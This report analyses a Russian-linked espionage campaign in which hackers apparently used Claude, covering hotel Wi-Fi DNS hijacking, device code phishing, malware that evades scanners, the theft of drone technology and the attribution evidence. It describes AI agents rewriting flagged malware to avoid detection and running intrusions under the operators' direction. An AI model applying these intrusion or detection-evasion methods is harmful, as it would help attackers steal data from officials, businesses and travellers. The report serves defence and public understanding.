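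Anthropic does not define a targeting decision. If the term covers only choices such as which ministry to attack, Claude might have had considerable freedom within each victim's network. If it also covers choices such as which mailbox to open once inside, the hackers supervised Claude closely. Anthropic writes that Claude moved through networks "under the actor's direction", which suggests closer supervision, but does not say how often anyone stepped in.

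According to Anthropic's closing analysis, scheduled jobs also ran unattended, renewing the group's stolen tokens and copying files from victims' cloud storage. Claude may have written scripts for these jobs and had no part in running them, so they do not necessarily show an AI model making decisions. The rebuilding loop is better evidence of autonomy, because the agents had to work out what had triggered a detection and decide what to change.

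In November 2025 Anthropic called GTG-1002's campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". People chose the targets in that campaign too, but Claude then worked for hours at a time between approvals. By Anthropic's account, GTG-1002 gave Claude more freedom during a break-in, while GTG-20006 automated more of the work around it, such as registering domains and maintaining malware. Anthropic estimated AI's share of the work for GTG-1002 but not for GTG-20006, so the two can't be ranked more exactly.

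This evidence does not support press accounts that AI ran the entire Russian operation. Anthropic may have encouraged them by writing that the group "used AI at every point in their operations", which is easy to misread as meaning that AI was in charge throughout. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) is more exact and attributes only the detection and rewriting of flagged malware to the AI system.

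A campaign's autonomy is also a poor predictor of how much damage it does. Anthropic found that automation made attacks faster and cheaper and let them reach more victims, but a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises in its report.

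## May to July 2026: attacks through hotel Wi-Fi

In early May 2026 Storm-2945 began attacking hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi. Microsoft (2026) calls these attacks CaptiveCrunch. The hackers changed settings on the equipment behind the captive portal, the sign-in page that a hotel shows before giving access to its Wi-Fi. Guests trying to get online then reached a fake software update or a fake Microsoft page.

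Microsoft first saw one of the group's servers on 27 February and another on 28 April, although the February server may have had other uses at first. A domain with a Microsoft-like name followed on 14 May. The copies of the malware that Microsoft identified date from 3 and 10 July, and on 16 July some of the fake pages began asking guests to enter device codes.

Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues (2026) made the attacks public on 23 July in *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, a report for the security company ReliaQuest. They found activity going back at least to June and thought it resembled the work of Russian military intelligence, but did not name a culprit. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, passed on the warning four days later in *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026). Microsoft published its own findings on 31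 July and described the attacks as ongoing.

Russian hackers had targeted hotel guests before. Fortune (2017) reported that a group had broken into the networks of business-class hotels that July and taken control of their guest Wi-Fi, although researchers did not see it steal guests' passwords. In 2025 Microsoft reported that another Russian group, Secret Blizzard, was putting its targets behind captive portals by manipulating traffic at internet providers inside Russia. Storm-2945 could do something similar abroad because it controlled the hotels' equipment.

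### What a guest encountered

A laptop that joins a new Wi-Fi network first checks whether it can reach the internet by requesting a web page from a fixed address and comparing the reply with the expected one. Hotel Wi-Fi normally intercepts this request and sends the guest's browser to the captive portal. According to text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2026), Windows uses an unencrypted address for this check, which allows the network to redirect the request.

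The hackers exploited this arrangement through the hotel's gateway, the device that connects guests to the internet. In the cases that Capraro and colleagues investigated, the gateway also handled DNS, the system that turns a website's name into its server's numerical address. After changing the gateway's settings, the hackers could answer a request for any name with the address of their own server. The laptop's connection check then led to a page they had chosen, before the guest had clicked on anything.

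Setting the laptop to use another DNS service, such as Google's, does not prevent this. The laptop usually sends its requests unencrypted, so the gateway can read them and forge the reply. Capraro and colleagues recorded a request to Google's service for Microsoft's address, and the reply gave the hackers' address instead.

Encryption limits what a forged reply can achieve. If a browser requests an encrypted Microsoft page but reaches another server, it shows a warning because that server cannot prove that it belongs to Microsoft. The connection check lacks this protection, so the hackers could use it to send guests to their own domains, which had names resembling Microsoft's.

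Some of the pages there imitated the Microsoft 365 sign-in page so the hackers could capture what the guest typed. Others sent the guest to Microsoft's real page to enter a device code. Microsoft thought the hotel setting might make the request more convincing, since a guest joining the Wi-Fi expects to sign in somewhere. The setting also made the codes' 15-minute limit less of a problem, because the victim was already looking at the page. Capraro and colleagues saw this method in only a limited number of cases.

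The remaining pages offered malware disguised as a browser or operating system update. Some used ClickFix, telling the guest that an automatic driver repair or a Google verification check had failed and explaining how to run the hackers' program by hand. The pages also included instructions for installing an app on Android phones. The Hacker News (2026) stresses that controlling the gateway does not by itself infect a computer, because the guest still has to download or run something.

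Some guests with out-of-date iPhones may not have needed to install anything. Anthropic says the hackers prepared iPhone malware for hotel guests, and the only iPhone malware it lists for the group is DarkSword, which can take over a vulnerable phone when its owner opens a malicious page. Anthropic does not specifically say that the group used DarkSword in hotels.

In about a third of the cases that Capraro and colleagues examined, the hackers also tried to exploit automatic proxy discovery. This feature lets a computer get instructions from the network on whether to send its web traffic through an intermediate server, called a proxy. False instructions could have routed most of the computer's application traffic through the hackers' server, but the researchers could not confirm that any of these attempts worked.

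### How one Wi-Fi vendor leads to many hotels

Hotels often pay a specialist company to run their guest Wi-Fi, and that company may manage all its customers' networks from one central system. An attacker who controls the company can therefore expose the guests of all its customers, not just those who connect to a single gateway. Anthropic found that GTG-20006 had compromised at least three such vendors and used administrators' credentials to change DNS records.

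In July, Microsoft had also suspected that the hackers had reached services shared by several venues, because many of the affected networks used the same equipment and management systems. It was still investigating how they had first got in. Capraro and colleagues thought, with low to medium confidence, that the hackers had found management pages open to the internet and logged in with weak or reused passwords.

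These accounts are compatible, since a vendor's administrators can have weak passwords too. The hackers may also have broken into some gateways one at a time and reached others through a vendor. Anthropic does not say how the group obtained the credentials or how many hotels the three vendors served.

Suppliers were a common weakness in the hotel trade. London Geller College of Hospitality & Tourism's *Cyber Risk and Resilience Quarterly* (2026) documented twenty incidents between April and June that affected hotels, restaurants, tourism businesses and their technology suppliers. Very few had started inside the organisation they harmed.

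### How the group chose whom to pursue

According to Anthropic, the compromised networks sent the group each guest's traffic, IP address and device identifier, which do not necessarily reveal who the guest is. The group also stole guest information from hotel management systems. It could combine this information with data taken from guests' devices to decide whom to pursue further. They were particularly interested in people associated with Ukraine, including government officials and drone manufacturers.

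Anthropic does not explain how the hackers matched a device to a name. Many hotel Wi-Fi login pages ask for a surname and room number, which would be enough if the hackers could see what guests entered.

Capraro and colleagues concluded instead that the hackers were after business travellers in general, because they saw traffic to the compromised gateways from organisations in finance, law, health care, energy, retail and professional services. This traffic shows whose devices the gateways redirected, whereas Anthropic could see some of the hackers' later choices. Both findings would be correct if the group redirected everyone and then selected the people it wanted.

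eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Warns Russian Hackers Use Hotel Wi-Fi to Steal Credentials* (2026) says that the hackers redirected selected users, but Capraro and colleagues found that the gateways they studied sent all DNS requests to the hackers' servers. They took this as a possible sign of a less sophisticated or less careful attacker. On 23 July, however, they found a control page on one of the hackers' domains that recorded visits and could restrict who received a page or file. The hackers may therefore have selected users after redirecting their requests.

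### CornFlake, ChocoShell and FruitStone

The CornFlake implant gave the hackers lasting access to a Windows computer. When a guest runs the supposed update, CornFlake displays a progress window while it installs itself. Microsoft found eight versions of this window, including ones that look like a Windows update, a virus scan and an installer for a document viewer. CornFlake sets up several ways to start again after the computer restarts, and it restores any that a security product removes.

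CornFlake can record keystrokes, take screenshots, switch on the microphone and webcam, and copy saved passwords. It searches the computer and any USB drive for chosen types of file, such as documents, emails and encryption keys. Each round of uploads stops at 1,000 files or 500 MB, perhaps to make the theft less noticeable. The operators can turn most of these functions on or off after installation. It encrypts every session with a new key, so defenders cannot read recorded traffic without that session's key.

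ChocoShell steals browser cookies, saved passwords, Wi-Fi passwords and Microsoft 365 tokens. It runs entirely in the computer's memory, so a file scanner has little to find. The hackers can use the tokens to enter a hotel guest's work accounts from elsewhere, which makes the infection dangerous for the guest's employer. Removing the malware does not cancel tokens the hackers have already copied.

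Some of ChocoShell's functions require administrator rights. It first tries to get these without the user noticing, and if that fails, it displays the normal Windows permission request, which the user can refuse. One of its methods for collecting cookies closes the browser and then reopens it with the previous session restored, so the user may see only a brief interruption. After sending off the collected data, ChocoShell deletes many of its traces.

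FruitStone is the control panel, a web page from which the operators managed infected computers and reviewed what they had stolen. It grouped the computers by country and network and showed them on a map. An operator could browse a computer's files, request a webcam picture or remove the implant. Operators could also create new copies of CornFlake without writing code, by choosing functions and disguises in a step-by-step form. The panel was disguised as "CloudSync Console", a cloud management product from a company called Acuity Systems.

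FruitStone supported several operators with separate accounts, which suggests that the group designed it for a team. Microsoft describes a log-in system with protection against password guessing, but also says that all the panel's functions were accessible without authentication. It does not explain this apparent contradiction.

Microsoft says that Storm-2945 used AI for "a significant portion" of the hotel operations, but it has published limited evidence. The clearest sign is the explanatory comments in ChocoShell's code. Microsoft reports nothing comparable in CornFlake or FruitStone. *CaptiveCrunch* (Nair and Singh, 2026), a report for the security company Zscaler, nevertheless presents Microsoft's assessment as covering the development of both CornFlake and ChocoShell.

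Microsoft may have had better evidence than it published, because Anthropic and OpenAI helped with the investigation. Microsoft does not say whether the hackers used OpenAI's models. Anthropic says that Claude helped build and run the group's intrusion platform, but does not separate Claude's work on the hotel attacks from the rest. Some of the automation did not need a model. For example, FruitStone's form for building implants could be ordinary software.

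### Comparing the two companies' findings

Anthropic identifies its hotel case as CaptiveCrunch, so the differences between its account and Microsoft's probably reflect what each company could see. Microsoft analysed malware for Windows and found signs that the hackers were also targeting Android. Anthropic reports malware for Windows, Android and iPhones. It says the group had set up pages to deliver this malware, but that doesn't show that every kind reached a guest's device.

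Anthropic's CloudSyncSvc is probably CornFlake, which would make the main Windows implant the same in both accounts. The control panel's matching name, CloudSync Console, fits this but does not prove it, because the hackers could have used one cover name for several programs. Neither company confirms the link.

The scale of the attacks is much less clear. Capraro and colleagues found compromised gateways in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia. Microsoft referred to "several countries" but did not name them or say how many venues or victims there were, according to iTnews' *Russia-linked "Midnight Blizzard" group hijacks hotel wi-fi with CaptiveCrunch* (2026). None of the places named so far is in Europe, although officials and drone makers from Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe also stay in hotels abroad. The Hacker News adds that without figures for malware infections, approved device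 codes or stolen accounts, nobody outside the investigation can tell how often a redirection led to a successful attack.

### Advice for travellers, employers and hotels

Travellers can avoid the hotel's network by using mobile data, which Microsoft recommends where practical, though this may be expensive abroad or impossible in a building with poor reception. Anyone who uses hotel Wi-Fi should refuse updates, certificates, repair tools and security programs offered during sign-in, and check for updates in the device's own settings. Guests should not register for Wi-Fi with a work password. A hotel has no reason to ask for a Microsoft device code.

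For employers, Capraro and colleagues most strongly recommend an always-on VPN, an encrypted connection that carries all of a laptop's traffic through the employer's network. The hotel gateway then cannot read or forge the laptop's DNS requests. The researchers say this effectively stops the attack, but there may be a gap at the start, because a guest often has to complete the captive portal before a VPN can connect, which is when the fake pages appear. Employers still need to teach staff what a portal should never ask them to do.

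Microsoft suggests company-managed travel routers or hotspot devices that set up an encrypted connection before staff open anything sensitive. Encrypted DNS can also help, but many tools return to unencrypted requests when the encrypted ones fail. Capraro and colleagues found that only a strict setting, which blocks unencrypted requests, removes this weakness. But strict settings can prevent some genuine hotel portals from loading.

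Employers can also disable automatic proxy discovery if they do not need it. Blocking device code sign-in works against the hotel version of that attack too. Microsoft advises companies to give hotels less information about employees, their employers and their travel plans, which would make stolen guest records less useful. A government delegation may find this hard if the hotel needs names for security or billing.

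Any organisation with a captive portal could face the same kind of attack. The Record's *Russian hackers hijack hotel Wi-Fi networks to spy on travelers, Microsoft says* reports ReliaQuest's warning to airports, universities, health care facilities and shared offices. FOX 32 Chicago's *Hotel Wi-Fi phishing attack targets Microsoft logins* lists weak passwords, exposed remote management and late software updates as possible ways in. Operators can protect the gateway itself by using unique administrator passwords, keeping management pages off the public internet and installing updates promptly.

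A hotel that outsources its Wi-Fi cannot solve the problem alone, because an intruder with the vendor's credentials could undo any fix the hotel makes. The hotel can ask the vendor who has administrator access and whether anyone has changed the DNS settings. It can also search its records for the server addresses that Microsoft and ReliaQuest published.

### After the July reports

Anthropic says it disrupted the group's activity on Claude and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Blocking the hackers from Claude would not by itself remove them from a hotel gateway or restore the gateway's DNS settings. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft has named the compromised vendors or said whether those companies have regained control of their systems.

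Nair and Singh reported no new hotel attacks in their analysis of 11 August. According to ThreatRoundup's *APT29 Stopped Breaking In and Started Asking for Your Login* (2026), the security company CYFIRMA detected Midnight Blizzard as late as 28 November. This is the most recent sign of the group's activity, but it does not show that its hotel attacks were continuing.

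## Who was targeted and what was stolen, December 2025 to August 2026

The hotel attacks exposed anyone who joined the Wi-Fi, but most of the group's operations were more selective. Anthropic found that the hackers most often targeted Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic staff. They also repeatedly sought technology from companies that supply military drones.

Anthropic does not date the thefts. The period from December 2025 to August 2026 covers all the cyber cases in its report, so Kitson (2026), in *Russian hackers used Claude AI to automate cyberattacks on Europe and Ukraine*, overstates the evidence by writing that this group attacked its victims between those months.

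### Targets and results

Many of the organisations on the hackers' list may have lost nothing. In the table, "scanned" means the hackers examined a system from outside. "Targeted" means they planned or attempted an attack and Anthropic reports no result. "Breached" means they got in, and "data taken" means they copied data. The figures come from Anthropic.

| Type of target | Place | What was done | Amount |
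|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations in the hackers' planning, reconnaissance and live operations | Mostly Ukraine and Europe | Targeted | More than 20 |
| Government organisations | Ukraine | Scanned | More than two dozen |
| Military intelligence | Ukraine and Europe | Targeted | Not given |
| Organisations attacked through cloud email, including a prosecutor's office | Not given | Data taken | Mail from at least eight |
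| Drone component makers | Not given | Data taken | Mailboxes of at least two |
| Military drone maker | Not given | Targeted | One |
| Developer of a drone vision system | Not given | Data taken | One complete development kit |
| Former senior officials, through WhatsApp | Ukraine | Targeted | At least two |
| People connected to US foreign policy | Not given | Targeted | Not given |
| Hotel Wi-Fi vendors | Not given | Breached | At least three |
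| Users of camera-streaming services | Not given | Breached (access to live video) | Not given |
| Government technology authority | North Africa | Data taken | Over 300,000 identity records and registry data on over 500,000 companies |
| Government maritime body | Southeast Asia | Targeted | One |

Anthropic's figure of more than 20 organisations includes some that appeared only in the hackers' planning or reconnaissance and may never have received even a phishing email. Several news accounts did not make this distinction. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, and Kitson writes that the group attacked them all. Euronews' *Russia used Claude AI for espionage, disinformation and drone swarms* (2026) refers to attacks on more than 20 organisations, "including Ukrainian defence ministries",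 although Ukraine has only one defence ministry.

The number of confirmed breaches is smaller. The hackers stole mail from eight organisations through the cloud email platform, took mailboxes from two drone component makers, and broke into the North African authority and three hotel Wi-Fi vendors. If none of these overlap, the group breached at least 14 organisations. The developer of the vision system could be a fifteenth or one of the two component makers.

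The headline figure of "more than 20" also seems low given the scanning. The hackers scanned "more than two dozen" Ukrainian government organisations, which means at least 25. Adding the North African and Southeast Asian bodies, an intergovernmental organisation whose mail the hackers took, the two component makers and the drone maker brings the total to at least 31. "More than 20" is literally true of 31, but it would be an unusual way to describe that total.

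Anthropic does not explain why the two numbers differ. It may have left organisations that the hackers only scanned out of the lower number, though it says that figure covers reconnaissance. It may also have counted a ministry and its agencies as one organisation for one number and as several for the other. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine and steal military drone technology* (2026) gives both numbers without explaining the difference, and Martin repeats only the lower one.

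### Officials, diplomats and their correspondence

In Ukraine the hackers scanned email services and remote log-in systems. From the scans, the hackers could have learned which organisations kept their mail in Microsoft's cloud, where device code phishing works, and which ran their own mail servers that might have unfixed flaws. Scanning alone does no damage, and criminals and researchers constantly scan most servers on the internet. Anthropic does not say how many of the scanned organisations the hackers later attacked.

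The thefts from cloud email are better documented. Anthropic says the hackers took mail from at least eight organisations, and it describes three: a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental organisation. It does not name the countries of the first two or the region of the third.

Prosecutors, a military college and an intergovernmental organisation would each interest a foreign intelligence service for a different reason. Prosecutors write to each other about suspects, witnesses and evidence, possibly in spying or war crimes cases. A military college holds the names and career details of officers, some of whom will later hold senior posts, and it may correspond with foreign armies that help train them. An intergovernmental organisation's mail can show what member states say to each other before they agree on a public position. Without knowing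 the countries involved, nobody outside the investigation can tell which of this information the hackers wanted.

Anthropic says the group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data in total but does not break this down by victim. If the data were all email, averaging 100 kilobytes a message, 300 gigabytes would be three million messages. That is far more than a small team could read, which helps explain why the group used AI to extract and organise what it took. The volume is a poor guide to the harm, however, because 300,000 identity records stored as plain text might take up less than one gigabyte.

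The group also targeted individuals, including at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, through WhatsApp, by linking its own devices to people's accounts. InternetUA's *Anthropic зірвала масштабну російську кібершпигунську кампанію проти України* (2026) counted these two among the victims. That may be right, because Anthropic mentions them directly after describing how the hackers exported conversations, but it says only that the hackers targeted them. Former officials often stay in touch with people in office, and they no longer have a ministry's security staff protecting their accounts.

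Anthropic does not say how many people connected to US foreign policy the hackers targeted, what jobs they held or what the outcome was. They may overlap with the academics, diplomats and Russia specialists whom UNC7005 approached in late May 2026. Such people can know what the US government is considering on Ukraine before it announces a decision, and many work at universities and think tanks with weaker security than a government department.

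### The theft of drone technology

The hackers exported mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and targeted a military drone maker. They also stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system. Anthropic says the hackers seemed particularly interested in software for controlling military drones and for AI vision.

The Insider describes the target as Ukraine's drone industry, and InternetUA calls the robbed manufacturers Ukrainian. Anthropic does not give their nationality. It says the group's targets had a common theme of Ukraine and military drone suppliers, so the manufacturers are probably Ukrainian, but some could be based elsewhere because Ukraine also buys drones and parts from abroad.

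A drone vision system uses one or more cameras and a small computer that interprets the images. Some systems can recognise vehicles, keep a chosen target in view, or work out the drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored images. These abilities matter in Ukraine because both armies jam the radio link between drone and pilot and the satellite signals that drones use to navigate. A drone that can interpret its own camera images may be able to finish an attack without the radio link or satellite signals.

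The company that makes a vision system supplies a development kit so that drone manufacturers can build the system into their aircraft. A kit of this sort usually contains:

- software libraries, which are ready-made pieces of program that the manufacturer's engineers can use in their own code;
- a description of the commands the system accepts and the data it sends back;
- manuals and example programs;
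- drivers, which let the software work with a particular camera or chip;
- tools for installing and testing firmware, the software stored in the device itself.

Some kits also include trained models that recognise objects, or a simulator for testing without flying. Anthropic does not list what was in the stolen kit.

Companies commonly supply the libraries as compiled code, which a computer can run but people find very hard to read. The hackers therefore spent several days reverse-engineering the system, which means working out its design from the finished product. Martin writes that they used Claude for this. Anthropic's sentence about it does not mention Claude, but the company knows in detail what the hackers learned, which suggests that they did at least some of the work with its model.

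The hackers recovered the product's architecture, meaning its main parts and how they work together. They also obtained its hardware bill of materials, the list of physical components, and learned which suppliers the maker depended on. Software can reveal such details. A driver written for one image sensor, for example, identifies that sensor and often its manufacturer. The hackers also learned details of an unannounced product. Anthropic does not say where they found these, but developers often add support for a new product to their software months before it goes on sale.

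An opposing army would most immediately use the kit to develop countermeasures. If it included the recognition models, engineers could run them on pictures of their own vehicles to find out which camouflage, decoys or smoke confused the system. They could learn some of this from captured drones, which Russia has had plenty of chances to obtain. But the kit would spare them from extracting the software from damaged electronics, and its manuals would explain functions they might otherwise miss. Details of the unannounced product could let them start preparing for it before it reached the front.

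The parts list would help with attacks on production. It could show that a chip or camera came from only one supplier. Russia could then hack that supplier, sabotage it or try to outbid other buyers for its stock. The component makers' emails might also reveal customers, order sizes, delivery dates and the names of engineers. The group was also looking for people from drone manufacturers in the hotel attacks.

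Engineers could also search the firmware for security flaws. Using a flaw against a drone in flight would be harder, because they would need a way to reach the drone, such as its radio link or a software update they had tampered with.

Finally, Russian developers could copy the design, and some were already trying to build this kind of software. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes a separate Russian group that used Claude Code to write and test software for attack drones that would operate as a swarm without pilots. According to Internazionale, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that models had become better at improving drone software over the past year. Stolen code may therefore be more useful to a small engineering team than it used to be.

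Nothing published shows that the hackers passed the kit to Russia's armed forces or drone makers, or that anyone used it. The company could reduce the kit's value by changing the system's commands and retraining its recognition models, but replacing a chip or a supplier would take longer.

### Targets outside Europe

The largest theft for which Anthropic gives a record count was from a North African government technology authority and had no obvious connection with Ukraine. The hackers stole log-in details for the authority's VPN and used them to take over the server that managed its accounts. They took more than 300,000 national identity records and commercial registry data on more than half a million companies operating in the country.

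It is not entirely clear from Anthropic's wording where these records came from. Anthropic says the hackers took the authority's "full credential database" and lists the identity and company records as though they were its contents. An account server normally holds usernames and scrambled passwords, so the hackers may have used the stolen accounts to get the records from other systems. Or the authority may run a log-in service for citizens and businesses, and the records could be their accounts.

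An intelligence service could use identity records to find officials and their relatives, check who a person is, or make a false identity more convincing. A company registry can show who owns which business, although in many countries much of this is public.

The authority is an unusual victim for Midnight Blizzard, whose targets are mainly in the United States and Europe, according to Microsoft. But the group often targets IT service providers, and a government technology authority does similar work for other government bodies. An intruder there may reach several ministries' data at once. This risk is growing because about 45 African governments now run digital systems for public services, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026).

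The group's other non-European targets were mostly maritime. Anthropic first mentions maritime-related government agencies in Asia, then a single Southeast Asian government body concerned with shipping and ship tracking. It reports no theft from any of them. Anthropic gives no motive, but Russian intelligence may have wanted to know what Asian authorities can see of tanker traffic, since Russia sells much of its oil to Asia by sea and Western governments try to follow the tankers to enforce sanctions. Anthropic says the targeting extended to the Middle East but gives no details.

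Anthropic treats the Southeast Asian and North African bodies as exceptions to the group's focus on Ukraine and drones. Two cases are too few to establish why the group targeted them. The hackers may have had orders that went beyond the war, as one would expect of a foreign intelligence service with worldwide interests, or they may have found a working password and used it. The SVR also has a habit of using unrelated organisations as bases for other attacks, but this is a less likely explanation because hackers who only wanted a base would have had little reason to copy the identity and company records.

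### Unnamed victims and missing confirmations

Anthropic does not name the organisations or people in the table, or the drone companies, hotel Wi-Fi vendors and camera services. Apart from Ukraine, it does not identify any European country where the group had targets, so there is no public basis for saying that a particular EU or NATO member lost data.

Security companies often withhold victims' names because naming them can embarrass a client, interfere with an investigation or show other hackers where to try next. In this case, that leaves readers relying on Anthropic for nearly every figure on the thefts. Microsoft's findings support Anthropic's account of the hotel attacks but do not cover the drone companies or the North African authority.

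Martin, CyberScoop, The Insider and InternetUA report no confirmation of a breach from any victim or government. The Reuters story carried by Internazionale includes no comment from a victim. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. On 13 October, a month after Anthropic's announcement, the Institute for Security Studies still described the North African authority as unnamed.

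The victims' silence is weak evidence against Anthropic's account. Governments rarely volunteer that a foreign service has read their mail, and a drone maker would not want to worry its customers. Some victims may not know they were hacked. Anthropic does not say in its account whether anyone told the 300,000 people whose identity records the hackers took.

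## How the activity was attributed to Russia

No victim or government is known to have confirmed a breach, so the attribution depends mainly on Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither has published a complete argument linking the Claude accounts to the Russian state. Concluding that the SVR was responsible requires accepting five claims, some better supported than others.

| Claim | Who makes it | Published evidence | Stated confidence |
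|---|---|---|---|
| The Claude accounts belonged to one group | Anthropic | None | None |
| That group, GTG-20006, carries out Russian espionage | Anthropic | A Russian-speaking operator, methods and targets | None ("consistent with") |
| GTG-20006 is the group Microsoft calls Storm-2945 | Implied by Anthropic | The same kind of hotel attack, similar phishing and malware | None |
| Storm-2945 is part of Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft | Similar methods and victims | None ("assesses") |
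| Midnight Blizzard belongs to the SVR | The US, British and allied governments | Little, since most of their intelligence is secret | "Almost certainly" (Britain) |

Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes how the security company TrendAI scores evidence, tests for bias and uses a temporary stage between grouping related attacks and giving the group a final name. Separating these steps is useful here because the evidence that one team carried out most of these attacks is considerably better than the evidence about which Russian agency it worked for.

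### The accounts and the label

Anthropic does not say how many accounts GTG-20006 used or how the company linked them. Elsewhere in the same report, it counts 16 accounts for two Iranian surveillance units and nine for a team of Russian drone developers, and says it linked two clusters of accounts in a Chinese monitoring operation through shared infrastructure.

Grouping accounts can go wrong because more than one person may use an account. Anthropic found that one account used for virus research was a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Other hackers used stolen keys to Claude, so their work appeared to come from the keys' owners. Anthropic reports neither problem with GTG-20006. Finding the same tools, skills and target lists in different accounts would be good evidence of a single team, but Anthropic does not say whether it checked for this.

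Anthropic attributes the theft from the North African government technology authority to "the same actor" without explaining why. The grouping matters most in this case because the theft had no obvious connection with Ukraine. If the grouping were wrong, the theft might have nothing to do with Russian intelligence.

The first digit of GTG-20006, Anthropic's own label for the group, probably records a judgement that the group is Russian, but the label adds no evidence for that judgement. Anthropic does not explain its numbering. However, the labels begin with 1 for most of its Chinese cases, 2 for three other Russian cases, and 3 for the cases it traces to Iran.

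### JackPoterz and Anthropic's wording

Anthropic's main statement on the group's identity is that its attribution "is consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard." It also describes one operator as a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz" and whose "tradecraft and targeting are consistent with Russian state-nexus espionage".

"Consistent with" means only that Anthropic's evidence fits the public reporting, not that the evidence alone would have led Anthropic to Midnight Blizzard. "State-nexus" means connected with a state, and could cover an intelligence officer, a contractor or a freelancer who sells to the government. Anthropic does not mention the SVR in its account of the group, though elsewhere in the report it ties a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic to an organisation thought to have come under SVR control. In that case, an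 outside research group had supplied a tip and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

Anthropic also gives no confidence level for GTG-20006, although it does for several other cases. It had high confidence that the two Iranian units were associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies, medium confidence that a contractor ran the Chinese monitoring operation, and low confidence in a similar judgement about a group that tried to recruit Uyghurs in Syria. The omission may mean little, because no other case in the report's hacking chapter has a confidence level either.

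The handle JackPoterz is weak evidence, because anyone can invent a handle. Anthropic does not give JackPoterz's real name, location or employer, or say where the handle appeared. Speaking Russian also does not show that a hacker works for the Russian state. The same report describes Russian-speaking criminals who broke into hotel booking companies, and a Russian team building software for attack drones that Anthropic judged not to be a state entity.

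The choice of victims is better evidence. Former Ukrainian officials' conversations, a prosecutor's mail and drone designs would interest Russian intelligence far more than they would interest an ordinary criminal. But any of Russia's intelligence services would steal the same things, and so would a hired contractor.

### Matching GTG-20006 with Storm-2945

Anthropic says that Microsoft's July report covered "the method of theft and malware delivery used here", which Microsoft called CaptiveCrunch. Read strictly, this identifies a method, which more than one group could use. Martin correctly writes that Anthropic cited Microsoft's investigation linking the activity to Storm-2945, but Microsoft made that link, and Anthropic never uses the name Storm-2945.

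The details published by Anthropic and Microsoft nevertheless match well. Both companies describe DNS hijacking in hotels, ClickFix pages, device code phishing and hackers registering their own devices. Some less common details also match. The name CloudSyncSvc, reported by Anthropic, is almost the same as the one CornFlake uses as a disguise, and Microsoft found that ChocoShell, like the malware Anthropic describes, blocked new detection signatures.

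Two unrelated teams are unlikely to have done all this to hotel Wi-Fi within a few months of each other. Still, the two labels may not cover exactly the same people or operations. Microsoft does not mention the North African authority, the camera streams or the bulk export of WhatsApp conversations in its account of Storm-2945, perhaps because it could not see them. Both companies published indicators of compromise, so outsiders can check the two lists for the same files or for a shared server, which would be stronger evidence than a similar name.

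### Microsoft's case for Midnight Blizzard

Microsoft calls Storm-2945 an "operational sub-cluster" of Midnight Blizzard, meaning a part of the group with its own operations. It cites "distinctive technical and operational overlaps": technical similarities to Storm-2372, similar victims, and the ways the hackers extracted email and approached victims through messaging apps.

Microsoft notes that Storm-2372 also used device code and OAuth code phishing. By 2026 this was no longer distinctive, since criminals could rent a kit for device code phishing. Both groups also took email through Microsoft Graph, the standard interface for reading Microsoft 365 data. But an attacker who has stolen a Microsoft 365 token would naturally use Graph, so this adds little evidence beyond the similar phishing.

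Russian hackers often approach targets through messaging apps. Star Blizzard, a different group, used WhatsApp in 2024. According to DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report: Russia, Router, DNS, and Messaging-Layer Collection Operations*, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in March 2026 that Russian-linked hackers had taken over thousands of messaging accounts. The similarity in victims is also hard to weigh, because Storm-2372 targeted so many sectors on several continents that many espionage groups' targets would overlap with its own.

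The pieces of evidence are more persuasive together than separately, and Microsoft probably has better evidence than it published. It runs the service the hackers were breaking into, so it can compare sign-ins and device registrations across many customers. The "distinctive" overlaps may be in those records, but outsiders cannot check.

The case also depends on Storm-2372 being part of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft was at first only moderately confident that Storm-2372 served Russian interests. On the day it published its findings on Storm-2945, it announced that it judged Storm-2372 to be part of Midnight Blizzard, citing further technical and operational overlaps that it did not describe. It also did not say whether its work on Storm-2945 had contributed to this new assessment. If it had, the resemblance between Storm-2372 and Storm-2945 would be weaker evidence that either belongs to Midnight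 Blizzard.

The security company Volexity had suspected such a connection much earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Target Microsoft 365 Accounts with Device Code Phishing* reported that Volexity had medium confidence that at least one of the groups using the technique was CozyLarch, its name for a group that overlaps with Midnight Blizzard. Volexity tracked the other attacks under two separate labels. SecurityWeek reported that the targets since January 2025 had included the US State Department, Ukraine's defence ministry and the European Parliament, and that Volexity thought a single group might be responsible for all the attacks. Volexity's finding supports the idea that Midnight Blizzard used device code phishing, but it concerns attacks a year before Storm-2945's first known operation.

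Microsoft has not said why Storm-2945 still has a number instead of a permanent name. It gives new groups a temporary Storm number and replaces it once it has high confidence about who they are or where they come from, so the number may mean that Microsoft has not reached that confidence about Storm-2945. But Storm-2372 kept its number after Microsoft placed it in Midnight Blizzard, so Microsoft may instead be using the numbers to tell parts of a larger group apart.

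### The resemblance to a GRU operation

The hotel attacks first reminded researchers of a different Russian agency, the GRU military intelligence service. Capraro and colleagues compared them with FrostArmada, a campaign in which APT28, the GRU hacking group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, attacked home and small-office routers. In both campaigns, the hackers changed DNS settings on network equipment to access Microsoft 365 accounts.

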